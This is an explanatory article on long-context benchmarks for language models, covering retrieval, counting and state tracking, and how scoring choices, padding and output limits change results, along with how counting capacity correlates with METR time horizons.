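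NoLiMa removes the words shared by the question and the hidden sentence. One of its questions is "Which character has been to Helsinki?", and the hidden sentence is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum." Connecting the two requires knowing that the museum is in Helsinki. Chroma notes that 72.4% of NoLiMa's pairs need such outside knowledge, so a wrong answer doesn't always mean that the model failed to find the hidden sentence.

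In MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution), the model reads a long conversation containing several requests and answers that closely resemble each other, and has to reproduce one of the answers. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* gives the example "Return the 2nd poem about tapirs". *OctoLong* (2026) describes the scoring as string similarity, so a copy with a few wrong words can still get most of the credit.

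The latest models have nearly mastered MRCR too. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scores 100.0% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens with eight similar passages, and 96.3% on conversations of up to a million. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 91.5% and 73.8%. These are each model's best results at any level of reasoning effort. MRCR requires counting only up to eight, and the predecessors of both models could already count far higher.

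AbsenceBench tests whether a model can identify what has been removed from a text. For example, a model might see a poem followed by a copy with two lines deleted, and have to name those lines. A deleted line leaves no key in the copy for a query to match, so the model has to compare the two versions. Chroma cites AbsenceBench as a test that seems about as easy as finding a needle, but on which performance also falls as the input gets longer.

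### Answers that depend on the whole text

Two of RULER's tasks ask for the most common words in a long text, which doesn't require exact counts. *ATLAS* (2026), a newer collection of tests, replaced these tasks because frontier models already scored near the maximum on them. But when Belcak and colleagues ran RULER on texts of up to 500,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol without file access still missed about a third of the answers. A RULER score is therefore hard to interpret without the text lengths and the list of tasks.

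Despite its name, the version of Counting-Stars in the same study tests repeated retrieval, because the model has to report the scattered numbers themselves rather than a total.

OOLONG comes closer to testing counting. According to *TrajLong* (2026), the synthetic part of OOLONG requires a model to interpret individual records and combine them to answer questions about counts, comparisons and distributions. For example, a model might have to say whether a list of messages contains more complaints than thanks. It can get this wrong by misreading messages or by miscounting them.

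Graphwalks gives the model a list of connections between nodes with random names. Some questions require a breadth-first search, which starts at one node, moves to all the nodes it points to, and then to the nodes those point to. Others require only a node's parents, the nodes that point directly to it. Answers are scored with F1, which penalizes both missing and wrong nodes. If the correct answer has 10 nodes and the model lists 8, 6 of them correct, F1 is 2 × 6 / (10 + 8), or 0.67.

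According to Agentpedia, which cites Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 on breadth-first searches at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. On parent questions at a million tokens, it scored 97.5. Parent questions are close to retrieval because the model only has to find the connections that name one node, while in a breadth-first search it has to use the results of one step to take the next.

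*ACC* (2026) reports that MRCR and Graphwalks have become standard long-context tests for major models. Neither requires a model to track something that changes throughout the text. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tests that ability separately. In one task, 100 tables each have five cups and three balls, and a long series of swaps moves the cups. The model then has to say where the balls on one table are. Missing a single swap on that table can make the answer wrong.

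At 512,000 tokens, frontier models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 scored nearly perfectly on recall, but on the cups task and two similar ones they often did no better than a simple guess. Yen and colleagues used medium reasoning effort and told the models not to solve these tasks with code, so the results don't show what an agent with tools could do.

### When longer inputs are also harder

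In many of these tests, a longer input also requires more work. A longer Graphwalks input has a larger graph, a longer cup task has more swaps, and a longer row of identical letters has a higher total. A falling score could therefore come from the length of the text or from the extra steps.

One remedy is to fix the number of steps and add padding, as Latent List does with operations on a Python list. Chroma notes that padding with operations that cancel each other out harms performance more than padding with print statements, perhaps because the model still has to process the operations.

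Shan and colleagues varied the number of records and the length of the passage separately. With five records, Ministral 3 8B's accuracy when answering immediately fell from 73.3% at 1,000 tokens to 16.7% at 20,000. With reasoning, it fell from 96.7% to 70%. Longer passages therefore lowered accuracy even when the number of records stayed the same. Adding records also lowered accuracy in short passages, so both length and the number of records contribute to the errors.

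Chroma tested retrieval in a similar way, keeping the question and the hidden sentence fixed while adding text around them. It tested 18 models at eight input lengths, placing the sentence at 11 positions in essays by the investor Paul Graham and in research papers. One question was "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?"

For each question, Chroma wrote eight sentences to hide in a text, each resembling the question to a different degree. It measured the resemblance by comparing embeddings, vectors that represent a sentence's meaning, from five embedding models. In short texts, the better language models could find even the least similar sentences. As the text grew, accuracy fell faster for the less similar sentences than for the more similar ones. Because the same models had matched these questions and sentences in shorter texts, the difficulty of the match alone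 does not explain the drop.

Chroma also added distractors, sentences that resemble the answer but don't fit the question. One gave a college professor's advice when the question asked for a classmate's. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew with context length. Claude models tended to reply that they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. Both count as errors, but a user would probably prefer the first.

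Attention dilution would predict these results. A less similar sentence gets a lower match score, a distractor gets a higher one than ordinary text, and either change narrows the score gap that keeps attention on the right tokens. But Chroma did not look inside the models, so other explanations remain possible.

On average, all 18 models were better at finding a hidden sentence when the sentences around it were shuffled. This is odd, because a hidden sentence should stand out more in a coherent essay than in a jumble. Chroma offers no explanation. It also found that a hidden sentence was harder to find in the essays when it shared their topic, but sharing the topic made little difference in the research papers.

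The sentence's position had no noticeable effect across the 11 places tested, whereas the odd word's position did affect results in Chroma's copying test. This difference supports the view that position mattered in the copying test partly because it changed how much text a model had to write before reaching the odd word.

The experiment does not isolate length completely. Chroma wrote the hidden sentences to fit a common topic in the surrounding text, such as writing advice, so longer texts also contained more sentences on that topic. Chroma checked that none of them answered the question, but they could still draw some of the model's attention away from the hidden sentence.

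### How scoring changes the result

Suppose a row contains 297 letters, separated by commas, and a model answers 296, 300, 197 and 594 in four attempts. The table scores these answers in several ways. The third column uses the edit distance between the digits of the answer and those of 297, and the fourth shows the edit-distance score of a copy of the row with as many letters as the model answered.

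| Answer | Exact match | Digits | Copy of that length | Error relative to 297 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 296 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.997 | 0.3% |
| 300 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.990 | 1.0% |
| 197 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 34% |
| 594 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 100% |

The model's exact-match score is zero because it got every count wrong. Edit distance between digits is a poor measure of a count, since 197 scores as high as 296 and 300 scores lowest. If the model had instead produced copies of these four lengths, they would average 0.79, which seems fairly good even though every length is wrong.

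Relative error ranks the answers sensibly but can distort a trend. An error of three letters is 30% of a row of 10 but only 1% of a row of 300, so a model that is always off by three would seem to improve with length. Dividing by the expected count, as Yehudai and colleagues did, can make a model seem to get worse as the number of kinds of token grows. In a row of 200 tokens, the expected count of each kind is 12.5 with 16 kinds and about 3.1 with 64, so the same error of three rises from 24% to 96%.

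Partial credit can also give a high score to a model that hasn't tracked any changes. In one of Yen and colleagues' tasks, coins move in and out of piles of up to 100, and the score is one minus the average error divided by 100. In an early version, coins were as likely to leave a pile as to enter it. After 100 such changes, a pile is typically about eight coins away from its starting size, so a model that repeated the starting size would score about 0.92 if there were no swaps between piles. Yen and colleagues noticed the problem and gave each pile its own probability of growing.

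Exact match avoids these problems, but it can make a gradual decline look sudden. Suppose a model's estimates follow a bell curve around the true count, with a standard deviation proportional to the length of the row. Rounded to whole numbers, the estimates would be exact 80% of the time at a standard deviation of 0.39 and 20% of the time at 1.97, so the row would have to become about five times as long for accuracy to fall from 80% to 20%. In the models that Dai and Fan rescanned, accuracy typically fell that far within a tenth of the counting capacity (CC). A steadily growing error, scored by exact match, therefore can't explain how abruptly these models lose count.

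### Controls for a repeated-token test

Dai and Fan's data show how easily the set-up can change the result of a counting test. A reliable test needs at least these controls:

- A check of the token count, since a tokenizer may merge neighbouring letters. The check can also rule tokenization out. For one model, section signs added only a tenth of a token per letter but cut its capacity by three quarters.
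- Several delimiters. GPT-OSS 120B counted to 20 with spaces, 48 with commas and 122 with vertical bars.
- Several symbols. Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted to 370 with the letter "a" and to 53 with the Chinese character 汉.
- Repeated scans, even at temperature zero, the setting that asks for the most probable token every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepts this setting, but its five rescans put the boundary anywhere from 370 to 424, the widest spread among the ten models. Another 33 models in the catalogue offer no control over temperature at all.
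- The reasoning setting, with evidence that it took effect. Reasoning raised the capacity of the two GPT-OSS models by 64% and 113%, but lowered that of Gemma 4 26B by 40%.
- Enough room for the answer. With a limit of 128 output tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.6 seemed to lose count between 39 and 65, because it was writing out its count when the limit cut it off.

The test program also has to distinguish wrong answers from technical failures. One provider returned server errors that looked like successful but empty replies, and a program that didn't check for them would have recorded them as counting errors.

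Output limits also affect other long-context tests. Yen and colleagues found that models with reasoning often did worse than their base models, partly because they used up their limit of 16,000 extra tokens. Fang and colleagues observed that models copy more of the prompt into their reasoning as texts get longer. A fixed limit can therefore make a model look worse at long texts even if it would have reached the answer with more tokens.

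### Counting and longer tasks

A row of identical letters is an unusual input, so a counting score is mainly interesting if it predicts something else. Dai and Fan suspect that the score measures a model's ability to keep an internal summary of everything so far, which long tasks also require. To look for evidence, they computed rank correlations between CC and scores on 66 public benchmarks. A rank correlation equals 1 when two scores put the models in the same order.

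CC correlated only weakly with Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge (0.24), and SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair (0.31). It correlated much more strongly with the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models (0.83 across 24 models). A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model can complete about half the time.

Better models tend to do better at everything, so Dai and Fan controlled for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. If x is CC, y the time horizon and z the index, the partial correlation is

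r(xy·z) = [r(xy) − r(xz) r(yz)] / √[(1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²)]

The rounded scores that Dai and Fan list give r(xy) = 0.829, r(xz) = 0.655 and r(yz) = 0.904, which yield a partial correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.74 from the unrounded scores. The same adjustment reduced the high raw correlations for two other benchmarks, Balrog and WeirdML, to 0.07 and 0.30.

Dai and Fan found this result by searching many benchmarks, so some correlation was likely to look strong by chance. They corrected for this by multiplying the p-value by the number of benchmarks, and it was still below 0.004. But the calculation treats the 24 models as independent, and 17 come from OpenAI or Anthropic. Models from one developer share data and methods, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value implies. Without the six Anthropic models, the partial correlation is 0.65.

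CC also doesn't reliably improve predictions. Dai and Fan predicted the time horizons of each developer's models from the other developers' models. Adding CC to the general index raised the share of variation explained from 0.81 to 0.90, but when they resampled the models, the 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.24 to 0.30. Model size could also explain the relationship, since larger models count further and most developers in the comparison don't publish their models' sizes.

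The connection can be loose for individual models. Across four releases of Claude Opus, the time horizon rose from 100 to 719 minutes while CC stayed around 600. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which isn't among the 24 because it has no index score, has a horizon of 224 minutes and a CC of only 43.

Dai and Fan tested how well models track four objects through a series of swaps. This test gives a cleaner comparison because they chose the models and fixed the analysis before running it. Across 22 models with reasoning off, the number of swaps a model could follow correlated with its CC at 0.66. Beyond their limits, models had lost track of the positions but could still read the text. They could usually report the last swap, and they could answer when the prompt stated the final positions.

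Most of this correlation comes from differences between developers. It falls to 0.31 without the five Anthropic models, and to 0.24 when each model is compared only with others from the same developer. OpenAI's models could follow four to seven swaps with reasoning off, although their counting capacities ranged from 25 to 210. Tracking's correlation with METR's time horizon was 0.44 across 14 models, which was also weaker than counting's. If both tests measured the ability needed for long tasks, tracking changing positions should predict the horizon at least as well as counting letters.

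Correlations can't show that two tasks draw on the same ability, so Dai and Fan also had two models count while doing a second task. Following a chain of words reduced Claude Sonnet 5's counting capacity to 67% of its usual value, while control texts of similar length had little effect. Gemini 3.7 Flash's capacity fell to 81% when it also had to apply a rule to a grid, and to 91% with a control grid that already had the answer printed. Those two results were too close to tell apart. Other second tasks had no clear effect on counting in either model.
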